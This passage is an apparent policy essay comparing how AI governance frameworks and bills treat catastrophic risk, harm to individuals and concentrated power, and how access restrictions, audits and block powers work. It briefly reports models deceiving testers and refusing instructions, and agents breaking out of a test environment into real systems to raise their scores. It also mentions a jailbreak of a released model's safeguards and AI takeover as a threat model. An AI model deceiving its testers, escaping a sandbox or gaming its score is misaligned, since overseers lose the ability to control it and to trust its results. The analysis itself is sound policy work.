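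Bengio explains the change by saying that careful analysis is especially valuable at the frontier, where uncertainty is greatest, and that other bodies, including a United Nations scientific panel on AI, can cover the rest. These are reasonable grounds for leaving out copyright, but they are less convincing for concentrated power, because some of the main ways it could grow, such as automated AI research, depend on frontier capabilities. Lack of expertise cannot explain the omission, because the report's writing group includes Davidson and Hadshar, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, and Douglas, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

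### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) calls it the first binding international treaty on AI. The convention covers dangers to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, all of which are named in its full title. States must protect equality, privacy and other rights throughout the life of an AI system, and give people an effective remedy if the system violates their rights. The convention does not single out weapons or loss of control.

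The convention is more specific about concentrated power than any of the other documents. It requires states to take measures to ensure that AI does not undermine democratic institutions, including the separation of powers, judicial independence and access to justice. This clause addresses something close to the usual idea of unaccountable power. A government that used AI to decide cases in place of judges, and allowed no appeal, would find the arrangement hard to defend under it.

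The clause has large exceptions, though. States do not have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. The convention does not cover national defence at all. Each state can choose whether to apply the convention's obligations directly to private companies that are not acting for a public authority or to take "other appropriate measures". During the negotiations, civil-society groups including AlgorithmWatch asked governments to cover companies and public bodies equally and to reject blanket exemptions for national security.

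The groups had good reason to worry about concentrated power in particular. A leader who wanted to use AI against opponents would probably do it through the army, police or intelligence services and call it national security. The exemption has much the same weakness as SB 53's exclusion for lawful federal activity, because the government has a large say in whether each applies.

### China's framework

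China's main AI standards committee, TC260, has published an AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found nearly thirty risks in version 2.0, which is not binding. That version added a discussion of falling demand for labour and more detail on catastrophe, including the risk that terrorists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The remedies it listed ranged from removing such material from training data to "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. The first version had already mentioned AI that becomes self-aware and escapes human control, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*.

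Version 2.0 of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework divides risks into those inherent in the technology, those that arise when people apply it, and "derivative" risks to society and the environment. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* reports that the framework grades these risks on five levels, from low to extremely serious, based on how intelligent the system is, where people use it and on what scale. A regulator could therefore grade a biased school admissions system and a dangerous chemistry model on the same five levels. Neither the EU's code nor the International AI Safety Report ranks different kinds of danger this way.

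*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* points out that this system sorts risks by source rather than by kind of harm, so it puts related dangers in different classes. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which replaced version 2.0, keeps the three classes. A model that deceives its testers or refuses instructions is an inherent risk, an agent that starts a cyberattack on its own is an application risk, and AI that escapes human control is a derivative risk. The American laws would treat all three as loss of control or something close to it. The section on inherent risks also describes models that broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores, which sounds much like the break-in at Hugging Face.

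Harm to individuals is also spread across categories. Biased algorithms, leaks of personal data and false statements about people count as inherent risks, while injuries from robots and emotional dependence on them count as application risks.

The framework names state power as a risk only when other states hold it. Under supply chains, TC260 warns that certain countries use technological monopolies and export controls to block others' development and cut off chips, software and services. It does not name the countries, though the United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China. The clauses on personal data mention unlawful collection and leaks, but not government surveillance. *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on 央广网, the website of China's national radio, describes the government as the supervisor and companies as bearing the main responsibility for safety.

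Sheehan and Singer similarly read version 2.0 as reflecting the Communist Party's fears about losing control of information, about work and education, and about AI escaping "human—and therefore the party's—control". The officials who guided the framework see keeping the party in control as part of safety, even though people who worry about unaccountable power would consider a ruling party that nobody can vote out an obvious example of it.

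### Where each document puts the three kinds

| Document | Catastrophic risk | Harm to individuals | Concentrated power | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, Code of Practice | Weapons, cyber offence and loss of control, always assessed | Mostly among the examples to consider | Among the examples to consider | Voluntary way to meet a binding duty |
| Bengio and colleagues, 2026 report | Malicious use and malfunctions | Mostly malicious use, such as scams and intimate images | No section | None |
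| OECD, ten priority risks | Cyberattacks, disasters in critical systems, AI with the wrong objectives | Surveillance and loss of privacy | A priority risk in its own right | None |
| G7, Hiroshima code | Weapons, hacking, self-copying models, chain reactions | Bias, discrimination and privacy | Not listed, though democratic values are | Voluntary |
| Council of Europe, AI convention | Not singled out | The main subject | Separation of powers and judicial independence | Binding on states that consent to it |
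| TC260, Framework 3.0 | Spread across all three classes | Mostly inherent and application risks | Foreign monopolies and export controls | Guidance |

### Why duties cover less than the lists

Adding a danger to a voluntary list creates almost no work, which is one reason the OECD's list is so broad. When a duty depends on the list, each entry creates work for whoever has to carry out that duty. For example, a developer that wrote five scenarios for each risk it assessed under the EU's code would need 20 scenarios for the four compulsory risks. Adding a dozen examples from the wider list would bring the total to 80, each with its own analysis.

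China's binding rules also focus on a few risks, though different ones. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), China's rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI classify systems mainly by their capacity to shape political discourse, and much less by their potential to harm individual rights. Services that can influence public opinion must undergo security assessments. Sheehan and Singer likewise describe control of politically sensitive content as the main driver of binding regulation, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns. They expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards faster than the United States would, so its binding rules could come to cover more risks.

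The leaders of the EU drafting group justify their narrow focus by citing difficult trade-offs, legal constraints and the legal definition of systemic risk, which covers only dangers specific to the most advanced capabilities. Under the code, effort should also be proportionate to the risk. Another argument for the narrow focus is practical, since developers can test for most of the compulsory risks. A laboratory can check whether a model gives useful advice on making a nerve agent, but testing a model can't show whether its owner will become too powerful, because that depends on contracts, competitors and courts.

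The first draft, in November 2024, included large-scale discrimination among the main systemic risks, but the third, in March 2025, moved it to a list of additional risks for developers to consider. Critics objected that the drafters had rewritten the law. The Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group, protested that assessing risks to fundamental rights had become optional, and members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act made a similar complaint to the Commission. Their textual argument was strong, because the Act's definition of systemic risk lists fundamental rights alongside public health and security without ranking them.

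The final code partly addresses this objection. Signatories now have to draw on the wider list and follow a set process, so they cannot simply ignore discrimination. They can still decide that it is not a systemic risk, and a company that wants to avoid the extra work has an incentive to do so.

Defenders of the short list can also argue that other laws cover what it leaves out. This argument is fairly good for individual rights. A biased recruitment tool, for example, is a high-risk system subject to separate duties under the Act, and data protection law covers privacy. However, an employer that finds bias in its recruitment tool may be unable to correct the underlying model. The argument is weaker for concentrated power. Competition law can stop a merger or an abuse of a dominant position, but it hardly applies to a minister who gains power by using a lawfully purchased model.

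Companies may narrow the list further when they write their own policies. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) draws mainly on the EU's code, but this template from a non-profit that evaluates AI models is for a developer that wants to address "potential catastrophic risks". A company could follow it closely and give little thought to discrimination or to its own power. This may also happen outside Europe, since the code may indicate which practices will shape expectations of frontier developers worldwide, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

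## Whether the three kinds of risk can be kept apart

A developer that followed the EU's code could classify a biological attack, a biased hiring tool and a coup as systemic risks, while SB 53 covers only the biological attack. Researchers also disagree about the boundaries. Some count extreme concentrations of power as catastrophic risk, and some think ordinary harms to individuals can build up into a catastrophe. One argument for treating the three kinds separately in law is that they call for different remedies.

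### Concentrated power as a kind of catastrophe

The argument for including concentrated power in catastrophic risk has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A catastrophe is a harm that is severe, wide and lasting.
2. An extreme concentration of power would be a harm of that kind.
3. The risk of an extreme concentration of power is therefore a catastrophic risk.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) covers concentration of power in the same chapter as bioterrorism. It describes terrorism as "bottom-up" misuse by citizens and totalitarian rule as "top-down" misuse. It also counts a permanent dystopia, like human extinction, as an existential catastrophe, meaning one from which humanity could never recover.

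The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject one of them. The definition of catastrophe is easier to challenge, because it seems too broad. Tobacco has killed millions of people a year for decades. That harm is severe, wide and lasting, but legislators don't usually mean this kind of harm by "catastrophe", because it isn't sudden. Requiring suddenness would still cover an overnight coup, but would exclude a company's capture of a government over 20 years. Those who count concentrated power as a catastrophic risk could reply that suddenness matters only because it leaves no time to respond. A slow takeover can also leave no time, if people notice it only after the courts and newspapers have lost their independence.

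To test the premise about power, suppose a president commands AI-run police and army units that obey nobody else. The president cancels all future elections and dismisses the supreme court. Nobody dies, shops stay open and people still get their wages. The change is wide, because it affects all 60 million people in the country, but it is less obviously severe. If the president governs well, most of them may notice no difference in their daily lives.

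One reply is that they have already lost something serious. A slave with a kind master is still a slave, because the master could turn cruel at any time and the slave could do nothing about it. This will convince people who think freedom means not depending on somebody else's goodwill, but perhaps not others.

Another reply doesn't depend on a theory of freedom. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance each year that whoever is president attempts something disastrous, such as a mass killing of opponents, and that courts, voters and officials stop nine attempts in ten. Over 50 years, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is about 10 per cent with those checks and about 64 per cent without them. On this view, the coup is what engineers call a hazardous event, and the severe harm may come later. The possibility of later harm is enough for the argument, because its conclusion is about a risk.

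Just after a coup, nobody could know whether the new regime would last. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that it might, because AI could help a dictatorship survive moments, such as the dictator's death, when many have fallen. SB 53's definition would still not cover the coup, but that doesn't refute the argument, which is about what a definition of catastrophe should cover.

A more practical objection is that regulators should not judge political legitimacy. Suppose the law treated concentrated power as a catastrophic risk. The agency that checks whether a model can help make nerve gas would then also have to judge whether a president's emergency decree was a proper response to a crisis or the start of a coup. Scientists can investigate the first question by testing the model, but the second is political, and the president may have appointed the head of the agency. An agency with the power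 to call a government illegitimate could also use that power against an elected government it disliked.

Courts and election commissions already make judgements of this sort, so the objection must be that a safety regulator is the wrong body to make them. The regulator could avoid some of the difficulty by examining AI systems rather than governments. A hidden loyalty in a military model is a defect whoever benefits from it, and an engineer can look for one without having an opinion about the election. But such an examination would miss a president who gained the same control openly, through purchases that the legislature had approved. The objection is therefore a good reason to give the job to another body, but it doesn't show that the coup would not be a catastrophe.

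### How individual harms could build up

Kasirzadeh (2024) observes in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that people usually separate existential risks from social ones by how far the harm reaches and whether society can recover. In 2023 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said his worries about existential risk "are different" from the researcher Timnit Gebru's ethical concerns, which he did not consider "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh accepts that the division is useful but argues that it neglects how social harms might lead to an existential catastrophe.

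The simplest way for harm to individuals to become a large-scale risk is to spread. In *TASRA*, a taxonomy of large-scale risks, Critch and Russell (2023) argue that such harm should count as "societal-scale" once it is widespread enough. One of their invented stories starts with an algorithm that predicts whether a person is likely to be arrested. Employers use it to reject applicants who resemble past criminals. More of these people become unemployed and some steal to meet basic needs, so the police, who use the same algorithm, arrest more of them. The arrests then feed back into the predictions. Each rejection harms one person, but together the rejections create a group of people who can hardly get work.

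That would be a grave injustice without necessarily being a catastrophe. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, makes the stronger argument. A polycrisis is a set of crises that make one another worse, and the model consists of three claims:

1. AI will cause several different kinds of harm.
2. The harms will interact, so that together they are much worse than the sum of what each would cause alone.
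3. The total will be large enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe.

Bales does not try to show that any of this is likely, only that it is plausible enough to investigate.

The claim about several harms is the least controversial. Bales's list includes cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, accidents, unemployment and the concentration of wealth and power. Bales concedes that the division is partly a matter of convenience, and the harms could be divided further, but their number doesn't seem to matter because the argument depends on how they affect one another. Bales's deliberate omission of AI's benefits matters more. If AI helped to defend computer systems more than it helped to attack them, for example, cyberattacks might drop off the list.

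As an invented example of interaction, suppose a cyberattack on hospitals would kill 20 people by itself, because staff could switch to paper records within a day, and false medical advice spreading online would kill 30 by itself. If both happen in the same week, patients don't believe official messages about which hospitals are open, and 200 people die. The interaction causes the 150 deaths beyond the 50 expected from the two events separately.

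Bales thinks this could happen across a whole society because some harms make it less able to deal with others. Unemployment and inequality can cause unrest, which makes a state less effective. Responding to one emergency uses up people and money, as it did in Britain during Covid, when hospitals had little spare capacity. The people with the most power to act may also have the least reason to, because the rich can buy protection from many of the harms. Disinformation makes it harder to agree on what the problem is.

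But harms can also reduce one another. A dramatic accident might persuade a government to regulate AI carefully, which might then prevent other harms. Bales mentions this possibility but sets it aside to study how things could go badly wrong. Bales therefore shows how harms could make one another worse, but not whether they would do so overall.

The last claim is the most speculative. Bales describes three routes from interacting harms to catastrophe: extreme concentration of power, a gradual loss of human influence over institutions, and a takeover by AI systems, which a weakened society would be less able to resist. Concentrated power is both one of the initial harms and one of the possible catastrophes. If Bales is right, the three kinds of danger can be stages of a single process, and a government that prepared for a takeover but ignored bias and unemployment would be neglecting some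 of the causes.

The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Kasirzadeh quotes, uses "catastrophe" for "a single decisive event" and excludes combinations of events that are bad only in sum. Kasirzadeh's version of the argument can partly meet this condition. In it, small disruptions weaken a society until some event triggers a collapse, so there is a decisive moment, but the trigger may be minor. A law that covered only the trigger would come too late and might blame the wrong people. If a bank failure brought down a country already weakened by ten years of fraud, unemployment and distrust, better supervision of that bank might only have delayed the collapse.

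The objection that slow harms can be corrected as they appear is harder to answer, because societies often do correct them. Small amounts of lead in food can damage mental health without anyone noticing at a particular meal, and Critch and Russell credit regulation with preventing this. Even fast harms are sometimes reversible. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes, but people intervened and reversed the damage.

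One reply draws on the Collingridge dilemma, which the legal scholar Kolt (2024) cites in *Algorithmic Black Swans*. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody can foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Critch and Russell illustrate this with a story about a "production web" of fully automated companies. The companies make life cheaper and better for years, then gradually use up land, water and air that people need. The change is too slow to provoke a collective response, and by the time everyone agrees there is a problem, people rely on the companies for their basic needs.

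The other reply is that the harms may damage the institutions that are supposed to correct them. Suppose an agency receives 900 complaints about AI a year and can resolve 1,000, so no backlog builds up. If budget cuts and unrest reduce its capacity to 800, it ends the first year with 100 unresolved complaints. Suppose also that every 100 complaints in the backlog take up staff time that could have resolved another 20. The backlog then grows to 220 in the second year and 364 in the third, and it keeps growing faster even though the number of new complaints stays the same. A society's ability to correct slow harms therefore depends on its spare capacity, which AI might reduce.

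The argument from accumulation does not make every individual harm a catastrophic risk. Doctors distinguish smoking from the cancer it causes, and a biased hiring decision can contribute to a catastrophe without being one. If legislators called every possible contributing cause a catastrophic risk, the term would no longer help them decide what to do first. Bales suggests giving priority to harms that concentrate power or weaken a society's ability to think and cooperate. By that test, disinformation that destroys trust in an election authority would take priority over a fraud that costs the same amount of money, because people need the authority to deal with later problems.

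### The case for separate treatment

Even if concentrated power can be a catastrophe and individual harms can lead to one, the law may still have reason to separate them. The argument runs:

1. The three kinds of danger differ in their causes, in the evidence for them, in how reversible they are and in the remedies that work.
2. Rules designed for one kind will therefore often fail for another.
3. So the law should treat them separately.

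Kolt's article supports the premise about rules, although its main subject is the neglect of large-scale risks. Kolt argues that lawmakers, like other people, tend to overlook "black swans", which are events with extreme effects that are hard to predict but easy to explain afterwards. He also argues that conventional risk analysis encourages lawmakers to dismiss anything that seems improbable or is hard to quantify. Rules about AI then develop around documented harms.

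Kolt found this pattern in the drafts of the EU's AI Act, which borrowed its approach from product safety law and so concentrated on dangers to individual consumers. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights addressed its principles to "you", the person whose data or job application was at stake. A Canadian bill defined harm as injury, property damage or economic loss suffered by an individual. These approaches suited harm to individuals but had little to offer against a danger to a country's institutions. The criticism is now partly out of date, since the final AI Act has rules on systemic risk and SB 53 deals only with catastrophe. In both cases legislators wrote separate provisions for large risks, which is some evidence for Kolt's view.

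The four differences are not equally convincing, however. Causes overlap a good deal. Kolt points out that a flaw in a general-purpose model can spread to every product built on it, so the same flaw might lead to an unfair loan decision in one product and a failed water pump in another. In 2017 a weakness in widely used software exposed the financial records of 143 million people. Fixing it earlier would have protected both those people and the financial system.

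The difference in evidence is clearer, though not complete, because near misses give some warning of catastrophes, and people outside the company that runs a biased system may be unable to see its errors.

Reversibility is the weakest of the four criteria for separating the three kinds of risk. A suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot is as irreversible for that person as a death in a pandemic. A fraud that takes $1.5 billion can exceed SB 53's property threshold, yet a court could order most of the money returned. Concentrated power can also be reversed, since some dictatorships fall. Legislators who want to know whether they can undo a harm have to look at the particular harm, not just its category.

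The best reason to keep the three kinds of risk apart is that they need different remedies. A court can order an employer to compensate 12 people its software unfairly rejected, and the cost gives other employers a reason to check their own software. Kolt contrasts this with an attack through the AI systems that control aviation, which is at least as bad as 11 September 2001 and sets off a war. No payment could make up for that. The threat of a lawsuit would also deter the developer too little, because a company with $10 billion in assets that caused $1 trillion of damage could pay its victims at most 1 per cent of their losses. Neither compensation nor safety tests would do much about concentrated power, such as a minister whom nobody can remove.

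Different kinds of risk may need different rules for making decisions. Where officials know how often a harm occurs, they can compare average costs and benefits. Where they cannot estimate a probability, Kolt recommends the maximin principle, which means choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose a government can approve a new model now or delay it for six months of tests. The delay would cost $5 billion, but the tests might reveal that the model could help someone start a pandemic, and nobody can say how likely that is. Under maximin, the government would choose the delay. The same principle would be absurd for a tool that screens job applications. The worst outcome is that the tool rejects every good candidate, and a regulator who looked only at that outcome would never approve such a tool, however reliable its record. Kolt notes that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein,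 who has explored the principle in the most detail, also considers it a poor guide to most public policy.

Separate treatment might also mean separate regulators. Kolt quotes the economist Jón Daníelsson, who warns that a single financial regulator tends to prefer uniformity and to share the aims of established companies. If several agencies supervise AI, the failure or capture of one would not necessarily disable the rest. But a developer might have to explain the same flaw to three agencies, each of which sees only part of the problem. A sensible compromise would let the agencies share tests and incident reports while applying different remedies. This would not settle what to do when a remedy for one danger makes another worse.

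### A dangerous model in a few hands

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find and exploit previously unknown software weaknesses. Under a scheme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic at first gave it only to a fixed group of companies that run critical infrastructure, so that they could repair their own systems (Stimson Center, *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, 2026).

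The case for restricting access to a model rests largely on the number of users. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that when many people have access to something dangerous, one of them is enough to cause a disaster. Suppose each user has an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of using the model for a serious attack. With 50 users, the chance of at least one attack is about 0.5 per cent. With 100,000 users, an attack is almost certain. Vetting might lower each user's chance to one in a million, but with 100,000 users the chance of at least one attack would still be nearly 10 per cent.

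The same restriction gives the 50 users an advantage over everyone else. A bank with access can find the holes in its own software, while a smaller competitor has to wait and could be attacked in the meantime. The users may also learn about weaknesses in programs that other people depend on. Whoever chooses the users can reward friends and exclude critics, even if the list began as a safety measure. Hendrycks and colleagues warned in 2023 that keeping powerful AI with a trusted minority could reduce terrorism but become an "overcorrection" that leads to totalitarian rule.

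Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, reports that by July 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI needed government approval for their lists of partners. The report relies on two people who spoke to CNBC, and the White House called participation voluntary. If the report is right, the government gained a check on the companies' power to choose who gets access, but the smaller bank still had none. The Stimson Center adds that the government had recently clashed with Anthropic over military uses of its models, so outsiders could reasonably wonder whether controls on access were also a way to discipline the company.

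Releasing the model to everyone would have the opposite effects, though perhaps not equally. The smaller bank could use it, but so could any criminal. Running a powerful model on a large scale takes data centres, which few organisations own, so free access would spread power less evenly than the means of attack. If a restriction ended when similar models became available, both the protection it provided and the privilege of those with access would be temporary. The Stimson Center cites an estimate that models anyone can download are only six to nine months behind the best closed ones. If a government restricted those models as well, the privilege could last much longer.

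### Attempts to avoid the choice

Anthropic tried to release most of Mythos while holding back the dangerous parts. In June it released Fable 5, a public version of the model, according to South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026). Access had previously been limited to organisations like the US government. When a request seemed to involve hacking, biology or chemistry, an older, weaker model answered it. In principle, this gives ordinary users nearly all the benefits and attackers very few.

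However, Anthropic decided what counted as dangerous, and its list included distillation, the practice of training a smaller model on a larger one's answers. At first Anthropic did not tell users when this safeguard had switched them to the weaker model, but after two days it apologised and made the switch visible. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* (2026), a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, accepts that limits on hacking and bioweapons seem well justified but objects that Anthropic also restricted developers who wanted to build competing technology. This distinction is useful because a limit on hacking protects third parties, while a limit on competitors mainly protects the company, although a copied model without safeguards could also be dangerous.

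The safeguards were also imperfect. On 12 June Amazon told senior White House officials about a jailbreak, a way of getting around them. The government then used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic withdrew the models for a time because it could not easily comply. Within three days of the release, the risk of misuse had returned and a few officials had cut off users all over the world. According to the letter, businesses and governments are now looking harder for AI that nobody else can switch off. Such AI would make each of them safer from Washington and Anthropic, but it would also increase the number of powerful models outside anyone's control.

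The Stimson Center proposes making attacks less damaging, so that access matters less. It wants governments to spend more on fixing software and protecting infrastructure, and criticises a proposed $700 million cut to the US cybersecurity agency. It also concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, since fixes take time. Making attacks less damaging is probably the best answer to cyberattacks, because a company can send a fix to every user. It works less well for pathogens, because there is no way to send a fix to every person. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the omicron variant of Covid had infected about a quarter of the United States within 100 days of its discovery. Better ventilation, protective equipment and early detection would still help.

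Hendrycks and colleagues prefer to let people use dangerous systems only through a supervised online service that checks who its customers are. Ideally, a "democratically accountable body" would control the most dangerous systems. This would still concentrate power, as any restriction on a model must, but the people who held it would have to answer for how they used it. A bank that was refused access might be able to see the criteria, appeal to a court and apply again when the restriction expired. Nothing about preventing misuse rules out this kind of accountability. But the body would need real independence from both the government and the developers, and either of them might be happy for it not to have that independence.

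*AI and Catastrophic Risk* (Bengio, 2023) recommends that an international network of laboratories research safe and defensive AI. If several countries had to agree on how to use the results, no single leader could easily take control of them. But each additional laboratory is another place where someone could steal a model. If each had a 2 per cent chance of a theft in a given year, a network of ten would have an 18 per cent chance of at least one. Sharing control therefore brings back some of the risk that restriction was meant to remove.

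A developer restricts access to a model most by keeping it entirely to itself. *AI: The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026) describes a November Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer think their most capable internal models can be released safely. The employees are debating whether to use future models only inside the company, and whether to train them at all. Using them only internally would prevent outsiders from misusing them unless someone stole them, but it would also give the company abilities that its customers, competitors and perhaps its government lacked. Not training them would avoid both the misuse and the concentration of power, but only if other developers also held back, since a company that stopped alone would let a rival take the lead.

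## Testing, audits and the power to block models

Lawmakers have seven main tools for making every leading developer, even the less cautious ones, control dangerous models. They can require developers to write a safety framework, test their models, publish the results, let outsiders check them and report serious incidents. The government can also fine developers that break the rules and, in some proposals, block models that are too dangerous.

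California has required frameworks, risk assessments, public reports and incident reports since 1 January 2026, and can fine large developers that ignore these duties. New York and Illinois will require much the same from 1 January 2027, and Illinois will also require outside audits. None of the three states gives an agency an express power to block a model, and the June 2026 proposals differ most on who, if anyone, should have that power.

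### Frameworks, tests and published reports

A safety framework is a developer's written procedure for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to use or release. The developer picks a danger, such as help with a biological weapon, and sets a threshold, for example that the model can guide an untrained person through making a pathogen. It then tests each new model against that threshold. For models that cross it, the framework sets out which safeguards the developer must add and who in the company decides on release. Under SB 53, a developer that breaks its own framework risks a fine, as Anthropic pointed out when it endorsed the bill.

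Under this arrangement, a company that promises to test for 30 dangerous skills breaks the law if it tests for 29, while a rival that promises to test for only ten complies by testing for ten. The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act would address part of this problem. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for every framework and would review them each year.

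The proposals also differ over what to test for. The Advanced AI Framework that Anthropic published in June names biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research and development. It leaves out the chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons on SB 53's list, and adds automated research because this could make the other three dangers worse or bring them closer. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law, includes all four kinds of weapon and adds progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. It is easier to show that a model has a dangerous skill than that it lacks one, because a model that fails to design a pathogen in a test may only have been asked badly.

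A system card, which SB 53 calls a transparency report, publicly describes one model when the developer releases it. Anthropic also wants a report every six months on the company's overall risk, covering the models it offers to customers and any substantially riskier ones it uses only internally. Readers of the public version should be able to follow most of the reasoning and reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk as someone with all the information. This standard is hard to meet because developers may black out trade secrets and security details.

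The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to send the Commerce Department a confidential summary of the risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months. These summaries would cover models that a company never releases, which a duty to report at release would miss.

### Who checks the developer

The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to have an independent audit every year of whether they did what their frameworks promised. Large developers are those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. Very large developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, would also have to hire a government-licensed "independent verification organisation" to check whether the promises were good enough. The organisation would report at least every six months.

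Under the bill, a model is "good enough" if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. Suppose a model would bring $40 billion in benefits but might help someone start a pandemic that costs $10 trillion. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes. If the chance is 1 in 200, the expected loss is $50 billion and it fails. Few experts could tell those two probabilities apart, so the verifier would have a lot of discretion. The test also doesn't account for who gains and who loses. The developer's customers would receive much of the $40 billion, while the pandemic could kill people who had never used the model.

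In most of these proposals, the developer chooses its evaluator and may pay for the work. The FRONTIER Act forbids payment that depends on an audit's result, but an evaluator who wants another contract still has a reason to be lenient. Anthropic's framework calls this danger "evaluator shopping". It suggests that agencies rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers, and that a common industry fund could pay them.

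The FRONTIER Act relies on licences instead. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately safe, unless it had spotted the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. The bill also protects verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only over a death or serious injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by "clear and convincing evidence". Perhaps nobody would take the job without some protection, because no small firm could insure itself against a $1 trillion disaster. But the bill protects verifiers so much that a careless one would risk little more than its business.

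### Incidents and penalties

California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and Anthropic's framework recommends the same period. New York gives them 72 hours. The FRONTIER Act would also give them 72 hours, and 24 hours to alert law enforcement if an incident put someone at imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

A short reporting deadline helps only if the event counts as an incident. Anthropic's framework keeps California's rule that a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone, so the break-in at Hugging Face a month later might not have qualified. OpenAI's blueprint refers to incidents with "deployed models", but the agents that broke in were taking part in a test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of the blueprint, compares the phrase "critical safety incident"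 with the wording of a 2022 federal law on cyberattacks against infrastructure. Four years later, it was still not settled which attacks companies had to report under that law.

The FRONTIER Act would allow fines of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted as a new violation. A single day's fine would hardly matter to a company just above the $5 billion threshold, but 100 days could cost it $100 million. Anthropic proposes penalties that rise with a developer's worldwide revenue and with repeated violations, which would work better against the largest companies. Neither kind of fine can undo a catastrophe, so the proposals also include ways to stop a model before it causes one.

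### Who may stop a release

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, directed agencies to design a voluntary scheme for early government access to AI models. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which systems are "covered frontier models". Their developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get access. According to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a draft in May had allowed 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14.

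The scheme rules out compulsory licences and covers only hacking, so it would not apply to a model that could design a pathogen but was mediocre at breaking into computers.

OpenAI's blueprint, published the same day, would make testing compulsory. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body within NIST, would evaluate the most capable models before public release. It could recommend safeguards but could not "approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would publish CAISI's findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

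The deadline prevents a slow agency from blocking models by accident, but it also lets models go unevaluated if CAISI's budget is too small. If CAISI could finish ten evaluations in the time allowed and developers submitted 15 models, five could go on sale without one. The Institute for Security and Technology makes this objection, and OpenAI partly anticipates it by asking Congress to give CAISI money, staff and classified computers first. The blueprint is harder to reconcile with its own principle that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must set the rules, because a company that received an alarming evaluation could publish it, explain why it disagreed and release the model anyway.

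Anthropic's framework goes further and proposes a way to "block or deter" dangerous models. It would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. An agency could act if a developer had not published the required reports, if the evaluator was unqualified or biased or had too little time or access, or if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could then fine the developer, bar it from releasing further models until it corrected the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use.

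The framework leaves open whether the agency should impose these remedies itself or ask a court for them. In an emergency, an agency that can act alone may take a dangerous model offline the same day, but it may also take down a harmless one. Having to persuade a judge first may leave either model online for days or weeks. Anthropic mentions a compromise in which a provisional order takes effect immediately and lapses unless a court upholds it.

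The FRONTIER Act gives the power to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The process would run as follows:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order, after giving the developer a chance to respond and fix the problem unless the danger is too urgent. It lasts up to 45 days.
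2. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request and has to show that the evidence supports the order.
3. The Secretary may replace the provisional order with a final one, which lasts 90 days. Each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at the time.
4. The developer can challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, which can overturn it if it is unlawful or "arbitrary".

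No court could review the provisional order until there was a final order, except on constitutional claims. A company could therefore lose its main product for six weeks before a judge considered whether the government had any evidence. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

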